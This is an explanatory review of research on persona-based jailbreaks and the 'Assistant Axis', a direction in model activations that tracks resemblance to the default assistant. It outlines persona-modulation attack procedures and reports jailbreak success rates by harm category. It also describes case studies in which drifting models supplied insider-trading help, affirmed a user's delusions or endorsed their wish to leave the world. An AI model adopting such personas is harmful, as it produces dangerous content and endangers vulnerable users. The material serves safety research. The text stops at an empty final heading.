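# Activation-space evidence that jailbreaks push models away from the default assistant persona

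## Personas, activations and persona-based jailbreaks

Chat models such as ChatGPT and Claude normally answer in the character of a polite, helpful AI assistant that refuses dangerous requests. A persona-based jailbreak is a prompt that assigns the model a different character that will answer what the assistant would refuse. Such prompts have circulated on social media since soon after ChatGPT came out. Since January 2026, researchers have been measuring how these prompts affect a model internally by tracking how far its internal state moves from the one associated with the assistant.

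### One character among many

In the first stage of training, called pretraining, developers train a language model to predict what comes next in books, news articles, code and forum conversations. These texts have many authors, so the model has to infer who is speaking to continue a passage well. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a story about a woman who asks a former colleague for a reference, not knowing that he wants the same job. To continue the story plausibly, the model has to track what each of them believes and wants. A model at this stage, called a base model, has no character of its own, so if it is given half of a politician's speech, it continues as the politician.

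The second stage, post-training, gives the model a default speaker. Developers present the model with dialogues between a user and an assistant, reinforcing the replies they want, such as helpful and accurate ones, and discouraging those they don't. The resulting instruct model still continues a document, but the document is now a transcript in which the model writes the assistant's lines. Post-training isn't strictly needed to produce a rudimentary assistant. Marks and colleagues recall that researchers in 2021 obtained one by showing a model fourteen sample conversations in which an assistant behaved helpfully.

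Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, compares post-training to choosing one character from an enormous cast and putting it centre stage. The model can still play the other characters, so an instruct model asked to be a pirate will respond as one. But developers mostly teach refusals in the assistant's voice, and the main concern in what follows is how well those refusals carry over to other personas.

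### Persona-based jailbreaks

A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model give an answer it would normally refuse. Persona-based jailbreaks leave the request readable but tell the model to answer as a different character. Many other jailbreaks don't use a character, and some of these hide the request in a code or a foreign language.

In the spring of 2023, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt tried several popular role-play prompts from a jailbreak-sharing site on 32 harmful requests (*Jailbroken*, 2023). The most successful prompt got on-topic answers to 75% of the requests from GPT-4 but to none from Anthropic's Claude v1.3. Claude v1.3 had apparently been trained against harmful role-play, and it refused even a harmless control question wrapped in one of these prompts. But for each of the 32 requests, at least one of the attacks that Wei and colleagues tried worked on Claude v1.3.

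A few months later, Shah, Feuillade–Montixi and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable and Transferable Black-Box Jailbreaks for Language Models via Persona Modulation*, turned the trick into a procedure. They picked a category of harm, wrote a question that the model would refuse, chose a character who would gladly answer it, and looked for a prompt that would get the model to play that character. The last step took the most work because models of the time tended to refuse such roles, so they had GPT-4 write the prompts. They covered 43 categories and collected 45 answers in each from every model they tested.

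Giving GPT-4 a persona raised its rate of harmful answers from 0.23% to 42.48%. The same prompts raised the rate from 1.40% to 61.03% in Claude 2 and from 0.23% to 35.92% in Vicuna-33B, an openly available model. The true rates are probably higher, because the automatic grader missed about a third of the answers that human readers judged harmful. Claude 2 had the highest rate, although its predecessor had refused nearly all role-play. The two models were tested on different prompts, so the comparison isn't controlled, but it suggests that training against existing role-play prompts offers limited protection against newer ones.

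The attack worked best for promoting xenophobia (96.30% across the three models), disinformation campaigns (82.96%) and sexism (80.74%). The harm in these categories lies largely in voicing a view that a well-chosen character would already hold.

All of these models are long obsolete, but the approach still seems to work. In October 2026, MLCommons, an industry and academic consortium, published *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), which tested eight open-weight models (models whose internals anyone can download) on 264 harmful requests, first plainly and then inside known jailbreaks. Averaged over models, the plain requests drew unsafe answers 11.08% of the time. Attacks in the role-play and templates category had the highest rate, at 35.7%, and attacks that wrap the request in a structured format had a rate of 32.8%. The rates for encodings, direct orders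 to ignore the rules and small changes to the wording were all between 12.0% and 14.9%.

The ranking is more reliable than the percentages. When Maple and colleagues checked their automatic grader against human labels, it flagged 37.9% of safe answers as unsafe. That error rate can't have held throughout the benchmark, because it alone would put every category's score above 37.9%, and none was that high. The grader's error in each category is therefore unknown, and it may well be larger for answers in narrative form, which they list among the harder ones to judge. The role-play category also includes fixed templates, the attacks were single messages, and three of the five larger models gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without it. The results therefore support only the modest claim that, in late 2026, role-play is still among the most effective well-known techniques, at least against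 open-weight models.

### Two explanations

Why should it work at all? There are two main answers, and they disagree about who is speaking when the harmful text comes out.

According to the first, the model has changed characters. Pretraining taught it to continue text by all sorts of people, some of them vicious, and the prompt is strong evidence that one of those people is now talking. Refusing was part of the assistant character, but a propagandist doesn't refuse to write propaganda, so a good prediction of the propagandist's next line contains no refusal. Marks and colleagues give the fullest recent account of this view, which they call the persona selection model and credit to earlier writers going back to 2022.

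On the second account, the model stays in the assistant persona throughout a persona-based jailbreak. Post-training rewards a model for doing what the user asks, and the user has asked it to play a character. The model complies, much as it would with a request for a sonnet, because its trained disposition to help outweighs its disposition to refuse.

The second account goes back to Wei and colleagues, who called the problem competing objectives. Developers train a model to predict text, follow instructions and be safe, and an attacker can write a prompt that makes these goals conflict. Their clearest evidence came from attacks that made little use of a character. GPT-4 answered 22% of the harmful requests when told to open its reply with an enthusiastic phrase of agreement, compared with 6% when told to open with a neutral greeting. It answered 25% when the prompt's rules forbade the usual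 phrases of refusal, and none when those rules were inverted. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) summarizes the idea as a conflict between "be helpful" and "be safe", which is how people now usually describe it.

The original account by Wei and colleagues was less tidy. They attributed the success of the best-known role-play prompt of the day partly to instruction following, because the prompt gives detailed instructions for playing the character. They also attributed it partly to pretraining, because the prompt makes the reply open under the character's name, and a refusal would be an odd way to continue such a text. The pretraining part seems quite similar to the first explanation. Instruction following and pretraining could also operate in sequence, with a model taking on a character because it follows instructions and then answering as the character would.

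A role-play prompt has several parts, any of which might cause the jailbreak. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026) therefore compares the persona, the fictional scenario and the instructions at the end of the prompt separately.

### The geometry of activations

Both explanations lead to the same harmful answer, so the answer alone can't show which is right. But they suggest different internal states. If another character has replaced the assistant, the model's internal state should resemble its state when it plays similar characters for harmless reasons. If the assistant is merely complying, more of its usual state should remain. Testing this requires a way to measure how similar two internal states are.

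A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it computes a list of several thousand numbers and revises the list layer by layer. (Llama 3.3 70B, one of three models in Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), *The Assistant Axis*, has 80 layers.) The list at a given layer is the token's activation. The running version, which every layer reads and adds to, is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, write the update as a plain sum:

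new activation = old activation + attention output + MLP output

Attention brings in information from other tokens, and the MLP, a small neural network inside the layer, transforms the information at each token separately. Since layers add their outputs to the residual stream, a researcher can add a vector to it too, and later layers will process that vector along with everything else.

A list of numbers is also a point in space, or an arrow from the origin to that point. A direction is an arrow along which some property of the model's behaviour varies. Real activations have thousands of dimensions, but two are enough to show the arithmetic.

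Suppose a model gives two answers as the assistant, with activations (5, 5) and (7, 5), and two answers in other roles, with activations (1, 3) and (3, 1). The averages are (6, 5) and (2, 2). Subtracting the second average from the first gives (4, 3), the **difference of means**, which points from the role-playing answers towards the assistant's. Its length is √(4² + 3²) = 5. Dividing by this length, as in *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026), gives a vector of length one, v = (0.8, 0.6). The Assistant Axis is also a difference of means, computed from far more answers.

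A new answer has activation (3, 4). Its **projection**, or how far it lies along v, is the dot product 3 × 0.8 + 4 × 0.6 = 4.8. The assistant's average projects to 7.8 and the role-playing average to 2.8, so the new answer is two fifths of the way from the role-playing average to the assistant's.

**Cosine similarity** compares two arrows by angle alone. It is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths, which gives 1 for arrows that point the same way, 0 for arrows at right angles and −1 for opposites. For (4, 3) and (5, 0), it is 20 / (5 × 5) = 0.8. In 5,000 dimensions, unlike in the plane, two arrows drawn at random nearly always have a similarity within 0.03 of zero, so even a similarity of 0.3 can reflect a real relationship. Actual activations bunch together more than random arrows do, so the similarity needed to suggest a relationship is somewhat higher than it would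 be for random arrows.

**Steering** means adding a multiple of a direction while the model generates text. In the notation of *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026), the activation x becomes x + αd, where α sets the strength. Take the new answer at (3, 4), let d be the difference of means (4, 3) and set α to 0.6. The answer moves to (5.4, 5.8), whose projection on v is 7.8, the same as the assistant's average. But the average itself is at (6, 5). Steering shifts only the part of an activation that lies along the chosen direction, and whatever else set this answer apart from a typical assistant answer is still there. (Strengths don't compare across papers, either. Here α counts in units of the gap between the two means, while Lu and colleagues scale theirs to the average length of the activations at that layer.)

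All this assumes that a linear direction in activation space can reasonably approximate a concept as loose as "being the assistant". Barez and colleagues regard the general assumption, known as the linear representation hypothesis, as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, and they list counterexamples. They add that a direction that steers a behaviour may be only one of several ways the model represents it.

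A difference of means also picks up every other average difference between the two sets of answers, so if the role-playing answers happened to be more poetic, v would partly measure poetic style.

A difference of means also requires the researcher to decide beforehand what to contrast, whereas a sparse autoencoder (SAE) doesn't. An SAE is a second, smaller network that learns to reconstruct a model's activations from a large set of directions, with a penalty that keeps only a few in use at a time. Each learned direction is an **SAE feature**, and many have a meaning that people can recognise. Marks and colleagues cite features for sycophancy, secrecy and sarcasm that are strongly active on pretraining text where people display those traits. When researchers inject these features, the assistant shows the same behaviour. People label the features after training, usually by looking at the text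 on which each one is active, and retraining the same autoencoder from another random start can produce different features.

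## How the Assistant Axis is extracted

The Assistant Axis is a difference of means, so how informative it is depends on the two sets of answers being compared. One set has to show the model in its default persona, and the other has to show it in as wide a range of other characters as possible. Lu and colleagues collected both sets from Google's Gemma 2 27B, Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, where "27B" means 27 billion parameters. These were the largest open-weight models they had the resources to run, but none was a frontier model, and all answered without step-by-step reasoning. They published the work in January 2026, and the International Conference on Machine Learning also lists the paper.

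### Persona vectors

The procedure grew out of a method for single character traits that Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues published in 2025. A strong language model uses the name and description of a trait, such as sycophancy, to write pairs of system prompts (instructions that a chat model reads before the user's first message). One prompt in each pair tells the model under study to show the trait, and the other tells it to avoid it. The model answers questions under both prompts, and a judge model scores how strongly each answer shows the trait. The **persona vector** is the average activation for the trait-showing answers minus the average for the trait-avoiding ones.

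*Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026), a philosophical paper on what in a language model might count as a mind, lists seven vectors that Chen and colleagues found in two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, for evil, sycophancy, hallucination, optimism, impoliteness, apathy and humour. Chen and colleagues used such vectors to predict and control the personality changes caused by fine-tuning a model on a narrow task. They also found that several of the vectors shifted together during fine-tuning, which suggests that the traits belong to some larger structure. That structure can't be identified by extracting one trait at a time.

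Lu and colleagues therefore started from whole characters. This required a change to the method, because a role such as "pirate", unlike a trait, has no clear opposite. Their vector for a role is a plain average, and they subtract only at the end, when they compare all the roles with the assistant.

### From 275 roles to role vectors

Lu and colleagues drew up the list of 275 roles by iterating with Claude Sonnet 4. Some are ordinary human types, such as gamer and engineer. Others come from myth or fantasy, and a few, such as hive and swarm, aren't individuals. Claude also wrote five system prompts for each role. As examples, the researchers gave it prompts for a programmer, one of which describes someone who loves to spend time debugging.

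Lu and colleagues then gave every role the same 240 questions, which they designed so that different characters would answer them differently. One question was how the model views people who take credit for others' work. Each role had five prompts, so each model gave 1,200 answers per role and 330,000 in total. They also collected 1,200 answers to the same questions from the default assistant. A fifth of these used no system prompt, and the rest used four prompts that told the model to respond as itself.

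A model asked to play a character sometimes replies that it can't and offers to help with something related. Lu and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, sort the answers. An answer counted as fully role-playing if the model gave itself another name or never mentioned being an AI, and as somewhat role-playing if the model still identified as an AI but had some of the character's attributes. They dropped all other answers.

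For each remaining answer, they recorded the residual stream just after the MLP in the model's middle layer and averaged it over all the answer's tokens. They then averaged the results across a role's answers to get its **role vector**. They did this separately for answers that fully played the role and answers that somewhat played it, so one role could have two vectors, such as "fully robot" and "somewhat robot".

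The averaging is meant to cancel out the effects of particular words and questions, leaving the character the answers share. It works best when the judge keeps many answers. But a role needed only ten answers in a category to get a vector, and ten out of 1,200 could easily come mostly from a few questions. Some role vectors may therefore be much noisier than others, and may partly reflect the topic of those questions.

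### Persona space

This left about 400 points per model in a space with thousands of dimensions. Lu and colleagues used **principal component analysis** (PCA) to find out how the points were arranged. PCA subtracts the average of all the points, then finds the direction along which they are most spread out, which is the first principal component, or PC1. Each later component is the direction with the most remaining spread at right angles to all earlier ones. If a few components account for most of the variance, the roles differ in only a few broad ways. Lu and colleagues call the space these components span **persona space**.

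| Model | Role vectors | Components holding 70% of the variance | Roles at one end of PC1 | Roles at the other end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 448 | 4 | bohemian, trickster, bard | engineer, analyst, researcher |
| Qwen 3 32B | 463 | 8 | bohemian, wanderer, trickster | evaluator, examiner, reviewer |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 377 | 19 | ghost, hermit, wraith | interpreter, tutor, evaluator |

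Persona space has few dimensions in all three models compared with the thousands available, though describing it takes nearly five times as many components for Llama as for Gemma. PC1 is similar in each model, with wanderers, tricksters and spirits at one end and roles that could plausibly be office jobs at the other.

Lu and colleagues could not compare PC1 directly between models, because the dimensions of one model's activations have no counterpart in another's. Instead, for each model they computed every role vector's cosine similarity with PC1 (the role's loading), then correlated these loadings between models. The correlation was above 0.92 for every pair of models. Later components are less similar across models. PC2 runs from collective characters (swarm, hive) to ordinary individuals (teenager, amateur) in both Qwen and Llama, with a correlation of 0.89, but Gemma's PC2 is closer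 to a contrast between informal and systematic roles. Gemma's PC3 has almost nothing in common with PC3 in the other two models.

Lu and colleagues projected the mean default activation onto the first ten components, scaling each so that the lowest-scoring role was at 0 and the highest-scoring role was at 1. On PC1, the largest component, the default assistant was 0.03 from the end with the evaluators and engineers. On the other nine components, it was between 0.27 and 0.50 from the nearer end, so it was unremarkable in those respects. The PCA did not include the default answers, and nothing in the procedure forced the assistant to one end of PC1.

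However, the PCA included the somewhat role-playing vectors, which come from answers where the model still identifies as an AI. Mixing them with fully role-playing vectors may itself create a component that runs from the assistant to complete immersion in a role, so PC1 isn't entirely independent of the assistant.

A second analysis avoids this problem. Lu and colleagues repeated the exercise with 240 traits in place of roles, using Chen and colleagues' method of contrasting prompts. PC1 of this trait space runs from traits such as conscientious, methodical and calm to traits such as flippant, mercurial and bitter. The correlation between models is above 0.81 for every pair, and four to seven components hold 70% of the variance. The first group are traits that developers want in an assistant and the second are traits that they try to train away, so the result fits the reading of PC1 as similarity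 to the assistant. (A similar PC1 also appears in the base version of Gemma, before any training as an assistant.)

### The contrast vector

PC1 is whatever direction the chosen roles happen to vary along most, and in another model that could be something other than resemblance to the assistant. This did happen in Llama 3.1 70B, an earlier relative of Llama 3.3 70B. Its PC1 didn't clearly separate assistant-like roles from the rest, and the default activation didn't fall at one end. Lu and colleagues therefore recommend a direction that refers to the assistant explicitly, and this is what they named the Assistant Axis:

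a = d − (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ) / n

Here d is the mean activation of the default assistant's answers, and r₁ to rₙ are the fully role-playing role vectors. The calculation leaves out the somewhat role-playing vectors. Lu and colleagues did it at every layer.

A toy example in two dimensions shows how this can differ from PC1. Suppose the consultant role is at (8, 3), the bard at (2, 4) and the ghost at (2, 2). Their mean is (4, 3). If the default assistant is at (8, 7), the axis is (8, 7) − (4, 3) = (4, 4), or about (0.71, 0.71) when rescaled to length one. The assistant projects to 10.6, the consultant to 7.8, the bard to 4.2 and the ghost to 2.8.

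PCA uses only the three roles. Their squared distances from the mean add up to 16 + 4 + 4 = 24 along the first dimension and 0 + 1 + 1 = 2 along the second. PC1 is the first dimension, (1, 0), and it holds 24/26, or 92%, of the variance. The assistant and the consultant both score 8 on PC1, so PC1 doesn't separate them. They differ in the second dimension, where the assistant's value is high. PCA gives that dimension little weight because the three roles hardly vary along it, but the contrast vector includes it.

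The cosine similarity between the contrast vector and PC1 is 0.71 in this example. In the real models, it was above 0.71 at the middle layer and above 0.60 at every layer. That is far more than chance would produce, so the two directions are clearly related, but they aren't interchangeable. A cosine of 0.71 corresponds to an angle of 45 degrees, so about half of the contrast vector's squared length lies along PC1. PC1 doesn't capture the other half, which consists of other differences between the assistant and the roles.

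Some of those differences may be fairly superficial. The fully role-playing answers were selected to exclude any in which the model presents itself as an AI. Default answers to questions about feelings or past experience will often begin by saying that the speaker is an AI, and the contrast vector would include that habit. Most of the default answers also had a system prompt, which helps because the axis would otherwise have partly measured whether there was one.

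Another weakness of the contrast vector is that it can't fail in the way PC1 did in Llama 3.1. Subtracting the average role vector from the average pirate vector would just as easily give a pirate axis, with the pirate at the far end. The evidence that the assistant's direction is special comes from its agreement with PC1 in the three main models and from experiments that change a model's behaviour by steering along it.

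Lu and colleagues also compared the axis with their trait vectors. In Qwen, the traits that pointed towards the assistant end included transparent, grounded and flexible, and those that pointed towards the role-playing end included enigmatic, subversive and dramatic.

### Repeating the extraction

In English, a smaller extraction on Qwen 3 32B produced nearly the same axis. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, repeated the extraction with 30 roles and 50 questions, both drawn at random from the original lists. The resulting axis had a cosine similarity of 0.964 with the published one. Two independent runs at the smaller scale had a similarity of 0.969 with each other, so the difference from the full axis was about as small as the variation between runs. The axes they extracted in other languages differed more.

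Yoo and colleagues also extracted a vector with Chen and colleagues' method, using the assistant as the persona to show and five characters from the far role-playing end of the published axis as the personas to avoid. This vector had a similarity of 0.831 with the published axis. The two methods seem to find much the same direction, although some agreement was expected because the five characters were chosen from that axis.

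Some evidence also suggests that the choice of layer isn't critical. *Extracting Persona Subspaces Through Iterative Nullspace Projection For Modulation* (2026) treats personas as subspaces of several dimensions in two smaller models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. The main components stayed fairly stable from layer to layer, with average rank correlations of roughly 0.70 to 0.85.

None of this tests the list of roles itself. Thirty roles picked at random from the list will mostly reproduce any slant it has. A language model helped to write the list, which includes many characters that few people would think of, such as egregore (a spirit that a group creates by thinking collectively) and eldritch. The axis subtracts the mean of all the roles, so a list heavy in fantasy would tilt it towards a contrast between the sober and the fantastical. A list of swindlers, propagandists and gang leaders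 would presumably tilt it another way, and might well be more relevant to jailbreaks.

The components a PCA finds can depend heavily on what is in the list. *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026) reports a PCA of 385 trait representations in which the first component, intellectual refinement and competence, held 37% of the variance, and the second, interpersonal warmth, held 22%. Competence is close to the conscientious and methodical end of Lu and colleagues' trait space, but few people would name that first component after an AI assistant. The two studies also used different methods, so the comparison is only suggestive. Lu and colleagues say their own list is probably incomplete and likely misses some dimensions of persona.

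### What a straight line can miss

The assistant end of the axis is defined by one character, while the role-playing end is an average of hundreds, such as a pirate, a hive and a grandmother. That average doesn't represent any particular character, so a low projection shows that the model is unlike the assistant but not which character it resembles.

A projection can also change for reasons unrelated to persona. Lu and colleagues measured how much of the variation in ordinary activations persona space explains, using 18,777 assistant answers from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real chatbot conversations. It explained between 19.4% and 33.6%, depending on the model, and any single direction within it would explain less. They think the rest mostly reflects the content and syntax of the answers. A low figure is to be expected, because everyday requests rarely call for a model to change character.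 If some of the remaining variation overlaps with the axis, a poem and a spreadsheet formula could project differently even if the model wrote both in the same persona.

Lu and colleagues concede that a linear direction is probably a flawed model of the assistant persona, because models may represent some information nonlinearly, and some of the persona may be in the weights without showing up in activations. Xu, Xu and Wu (2026), in *PersonaManifold*, go further and argue that persona representations lie on a curved surface. The straight-line distance between two personas can then be misleading, because it doesn't follow the surface.

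In a September 2026 paper, Xu and colleagues studied about 2,000 personas in three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They had each persona answer 40 questions and subtracted the activation of a neutral, persona-free answer from the persona's activation. They estimated that the resulting points vary in 15 to 23 independent ways, depending on the model and layer. They then linked each persona to its nearest neighbours and measured the distance between any two personas along the shortest chain of links. A step counts as longer if it is in a direction in which nearby personas rarely differ.

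A chain of links is usually longer than a straight line even on a flat surface, so the length of the chains proves little. Behaviour provides better evidence. Xu and colleagues compared a persona with two others, one that had responded similarly to 150 situational questions and one that had responded very differently, and checked which was closer to it in activation space. Guessing would be right half the time. The similar persona was closer in 60.8% to 62.1% of cases when measured by straight-line distance, and in 65.9% to 68.2% when measured along the surface.

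That is a real improvement, but more than a third of it came from weighting the directions differently, which doesn't require any curvature. The gain was 11 to 12 percentage points for the quarter of pairs whose chains were longest relative to the straight line, but only 1 to 1.5 points for the quarter where the surface was nearly flat. Professionals such as teachers and doctors formed dense clusters, while fictional characters and people with rare combinations of traits were more isolated. For the isolated personas, following the chain of neighbours helped more than reweighting did. If larger models are similar, a straight axis might work well enough among the tutors and evaluators near the assistant end and less well among stranger characters, which probably include many that jailbreaks use. However, Xu and colleagues didn't test the Assistant Axis, and a direction can reliably separate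 two groups even when they lie on a curved surface.

We also can't tell from a single number whether a model has lost some traits or gained others. *Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) used sparse autoencoders to break down the activations of Gemma 3 4B, a much smaller model, as it answered emotional messages. The model answered either as the assistant or as one of four characters: a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot and a dog. The characters kept many of the features associated with the assistant. One feature that makes the model validate the user's emotions was active in at least 99.5% of the assistant's answers and of each character's answers.

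The clearest difference Danilov and colleagues found between the assistant and the characters was an added feature, part of what they call Immersive Simulation Mode. It was active in 7.7% of the assistant's answers and in 90.8% to 100% of each character's. They also built a difference-of-means direction similar to the Assistant Axis, but used it only as a measuring scale and didn't claim it was the only direction that represents the assistant. Their results suggest that a model could move well towards the role-playing end by adding immersion while most of its assistant features stay active. A projection would look the same if those features had faded instead.

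Finally, an answer that projects halfway along the axis may not come from a character halfway between the assistant and a ghost. Beckmann and Butlin propose that persona space contains stable regions, each corresponding to a coherent character, and that models tend to settle in one of them. They describe the evidence for this as partial and note that the case for a persona space at all rested on one study with 275 roles. The measurement also averages over all the tokens in an answer, so the model could have begun the answer as one character and finished it as the other.

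## How persona-based jailbreaks and steering move a model along the axis

If a persona-based jailbreak works by replacing the assistant with another character, the model's activations should move towards the role-playing end of the axis when the new character takes over and back when the assistant returns. Lu and colleagues tracked Qwen 3 32B's position on the axis through one such conversation. They then ran larger experiments to test whether a model's position predicts harmful answers and whether changing the position changes the answers.

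### A conversation with an information broker

The first message told Qwen to play an information broker who helps people trade on inside information. The user then asked a mixture of harmful and ordinary questions, and Lu and colleagues projected the average activation of each answer onto the axis. The projection began far from the assistant end, and Qwen consistently supplied the unethical information requested. The projection moved further from the assistant end when the user asked about the broker's background and Qwen had to make up a life story. It moved back when the user asked for explanations, such as how a hobby trader might do research, and after enough of them it returned to the assistant's usual range. The user then asked about obtaining a fake passport, and Qwen refused in half of the sampled answers.

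Lu and colleagues take this as a sign that the assistant persona is an attractor, a state the model tends to return to when it gets familiar requests. That's plausible, but one conversation can't establish it. The passport question was new, so Qwen might have refused it half the time at the start too. The jailbreak was also several messages back by then, and Li and colleagues (2024), whom they cite, found that models drift from an assigned persona within a few turns because they pay less attention to the prompt that set it. This fading could explain some of the recovery, but it wouldn't alone explain why questions about the broker's past lowered the projection.

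Another problem is that the projection is an average over every token of the answer, including the harmful text. A broker boasting about his sources doesn't sound like an assistant, and that wording alone might lower the projection. The low projection would then be a result of the harmful answer and only weak evidence about what led to it.

### Measuring position before the harmful question

A second experiment mostly avoids this problem by measuring the model's position one turn earlier. In the first turn, Lu and colleagues gave the model one of the 275 roles in a system prompt and asked it one of ten harmless questions unrelated to the role. They recorded where the answer fell on the axis. In the second turn, they asked a single harmful question, such as how to carry out a successful ransomware attack. They followed each of the 2,750 first turns with 440 harmful questions, for a total of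 1.21 million second turns. The model gave its first answer before it saw the harmful question, so any harmful text it wrote later could not have affected the measurement.

The model answered the harmful questions more often when its first answer lay further from the assistant end of the axis. The relationship was fairly loose, with a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52, so position accounts for 15% to 27% of the variation (the correlation squared).

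The points also form something like a wedge, which a straight line fits badly. Models near the assistant end very rarely gave harmful answers, while the rate farther away depended on the character. An angel and a demon lie about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave harmful answers more often. Anthropic likewise reports in its own account of the work that some distant personas comply with harmful requests at substantial rates and others don't. Among these roles, distance from the assistant seems close to necessary for a high rate of harmful answers, but it isn't sufficient. A monitor that flagged every low projection would presumably catch most of the harmful personas, but it would also flag many that rarely give harmful answers.

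Lu and colleagues conclude that leaving the assistant persona makes it possible for the model to take on harmful traits. The two-turn design doesn't fully support this conclusion, because the role's system prompt is still in place when the model receives the harmful question. A prompt describing a demon could lower the projection in the first turn and, separately, lead the model to give a harmful answer in the second. The model's position on the axis would then be a result of the prompt and might have no effect on the answer.

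The same data could help settle this, but Lu and colleagues report only the overall correlation. Each role has ten first turns with similar instructions but different questions, so their projections differ somewhat. If lower projections were followed by more harmful answers within a single role, the role's description couldn't be the whole explanation.

Another direction, related to refusal, seems to predict the success of jailbreaks much better. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) describes how the success rate of jailbreaks changes when a model already has an ordinary role. The role of philosophy tutor raised the rate by 50 percentage points, and the role of performance engineer lowered it by 10. The researchers trained a classifier to find the refusal-related direction, and each role's average projection on it had a correlation of 0.94 with the success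 rate.

The comparison is biased in favor of the refusal-related direction, because averaging over a whole role removes noise that remains in Lu and colleagues' individual first turns, and because a direction fitted to refusal starts out closer to the outcome. The researchers also say they haven't established that the direction is causal. But the philosophy tutor is hard to explain with the Assistant Axis. Tutor is one of the five roles at the assistant end of PC1 in Llama 3.3 70B. If a philosophy tutor lies nearby, a model can become much easier to jailbreak without moving very far from that end.

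### How much of the movement is built in

The axis is the average default answer minus the average role-playing answer, so some of the movement follows from the definition. In the toy example with the consultant, the bard and the ghost, the assistant projected to 10.6 and the three roles to an average of about 4.9. The gap is 5.7, which is also the length of the contrast vector (4, 4). This isn't a coincidence. With a as the axis, d as the assistant's mean and r as the mean of the roles:

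d · a − r · a = (d − r) · a = a · a

The right-hand side is the squared length of a, which can't be negative. Dividing by the length of a, to get a projection in the usual sense, leaves the length of a. The average role therefore has a lower projection than the assistant whatever the two sets of answers contain, unless the two means are identical.

We therefore can't conclude much from the mere fact that role-play lowers the projection. The 275 roles even include a hacker, a smuggler, a spy and a saboteur, which could all plausibly appear in a jailbreak. The low projection at the start of the insider-trading conversation is about what we would expect given how Lu and colleagues made the axis.

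The definition of the axis doesn't imply a link with harm, because nobody sorted the extraction answers into harmful and harmless ones before averaging them. The axis could have been unrelated to harmful answers, or related to them in the opposite way. The definition also gives no reason for a model to move along the axis when nobody has asked it to play a role. Such movement is easy to check for, because most conversations with a chat model don't involve a role prompt.

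### Drift without an attacker

Lu and colleagues had three stronger models (Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5) play the user in four kinds of conversation: coding help, writing help, therapy-like talks and philosophical discussions about AI. For each kind, they wrote five user backgrounds and Kimi K2 came up with 20 topics per background, which gave 100 conversations of up to 15 turns. The users included a perfectionist graduate student who turns to chatbots for therapy late at night, when the therapist isn't available, and, in the philosophical discussions, a media artist who treats conversations as collaborative world-building. The models under study received no system prompt.

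All three models stayed close to the assistant's range throughout the coding conversations and mostly did so in the writing ones. In therapy and philosophy conversations, they moved well towards the role-playing end. The pattern held whichever model played the user. Gemma also drifted a little during writing, probably because users asked it for particular creative voices, and Llama drifted most in philosophy.

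To find out what caused the movement, Lu and colleagues converted about 15,000 user messages per model into embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning) and used regression to predict where the model's next answer would fall on the axis. The user's latest message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in position (an R² of 0.53 to 0.77), but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous answer.

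The results suggest that the model's position is largely set afresh each turn. If each message instead pushed the model a certain distance from its previous position, we'd expect the message to predict the movement at least as well as the position. "Drift" may therefore be a slightly misleading word, since the model seems to follow the user and ends up far from the assistant persona when the user's messages have also moved far from it. This agrees with the insider-trading conversation, in which a few practical questions were enough to bring the projection back up.

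The R² needs two qualifications. As Lu and colleagues point out, a user's tenth message depends on the previous nine, so it reflects some of the conversation's history. The regression also seems to have pooled all four kinds of conversation. If so, part of the R² would come from simply recognising whether a message is about code or grief.

The model stayed near the assistant end when users asked for checklists, technical explanations, edits or practical instructions. It moved away when they pressed it to reflect on how it works, demanded to know what its experience was like, asked it to write in a specific voice or shared something painful.

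Some of this movement may reflect subject matter rather than persona, since an answer to someone in distress will be warmer and less technical than one about software tests. Projections alone can't rule this out, especially since the meaning of the user's message predicts them so well.

The models' behaviour gives some independent evidence. In one of Lu and colleagues' case studies, a user came to believe they were developing a new theory of AI sentience. Qwen hedged at first, but its projection onto the axis fell as the user kept objecting to the hedges. When the user mentioned that their family was worried, Qwen assured them that they weren't losing touch with reality. In another case, Llama first said its primary goal was to provide assistance, later claimed a special relationship with the user, and eventually endorsed their wish to leave the world behind. It's hard to describe either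 model as the usual assistant speaking in a warmer tone. However, Lu and colleagues designed these conversations to elicit worrying behaviour, so they show that drift and harm can occur together, but not how often.

The 100-conversation sets weren't entirely neutral either. No one tried to jailbreak the models, but the simulated user's prompt began by saying that the purpose was to evoke "interesting persona behavior" in the other model. Most of the prompt called for natural, terse requests for help, and a person read all the transcripts to check that they sounded natural. Lu and colleagues suggest repeating the study with human users, and the prompt's stated purpose seems like a good reason to do so.

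Danilov and colleagues found something similar in two smaller models using a different method. When users expressed strong emotions, the immersive mode that normally accompanies role-play sometimes became active in the default assistant, which then behaved bizarrely and theatrically. Gemma 3 4B entered this state immediately, while Llama 3.1 8B did so gradually over several turns. They consider this the SAE-feature counterpart of drift along the Assistant Axis. The Llama result also suggests that drift accumulates in some models, which conflicts with the view that each message sets the model's position afresh.

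Coding may look safe only because the conversations tested were short. *ContextEcho* (2026) studies agentic coding, in which a model works through a long series of steps with tools. Its main session lasted 9,643 steps. Tests on 23 models from ten organisations found drift in models from more than one developer, although its size varied a lot. The drift mainly affected a model's tone and how it identified itself. Compaction, which shortens the earlier part of the session to save space, didn't reliably undo these changes. The changes in behaviour may or may not correspond to movement along the Assistant Axis, but they make it unwise to extrapolate from 15 turns of coding help to a whole day of it.

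### Steering a model into a role

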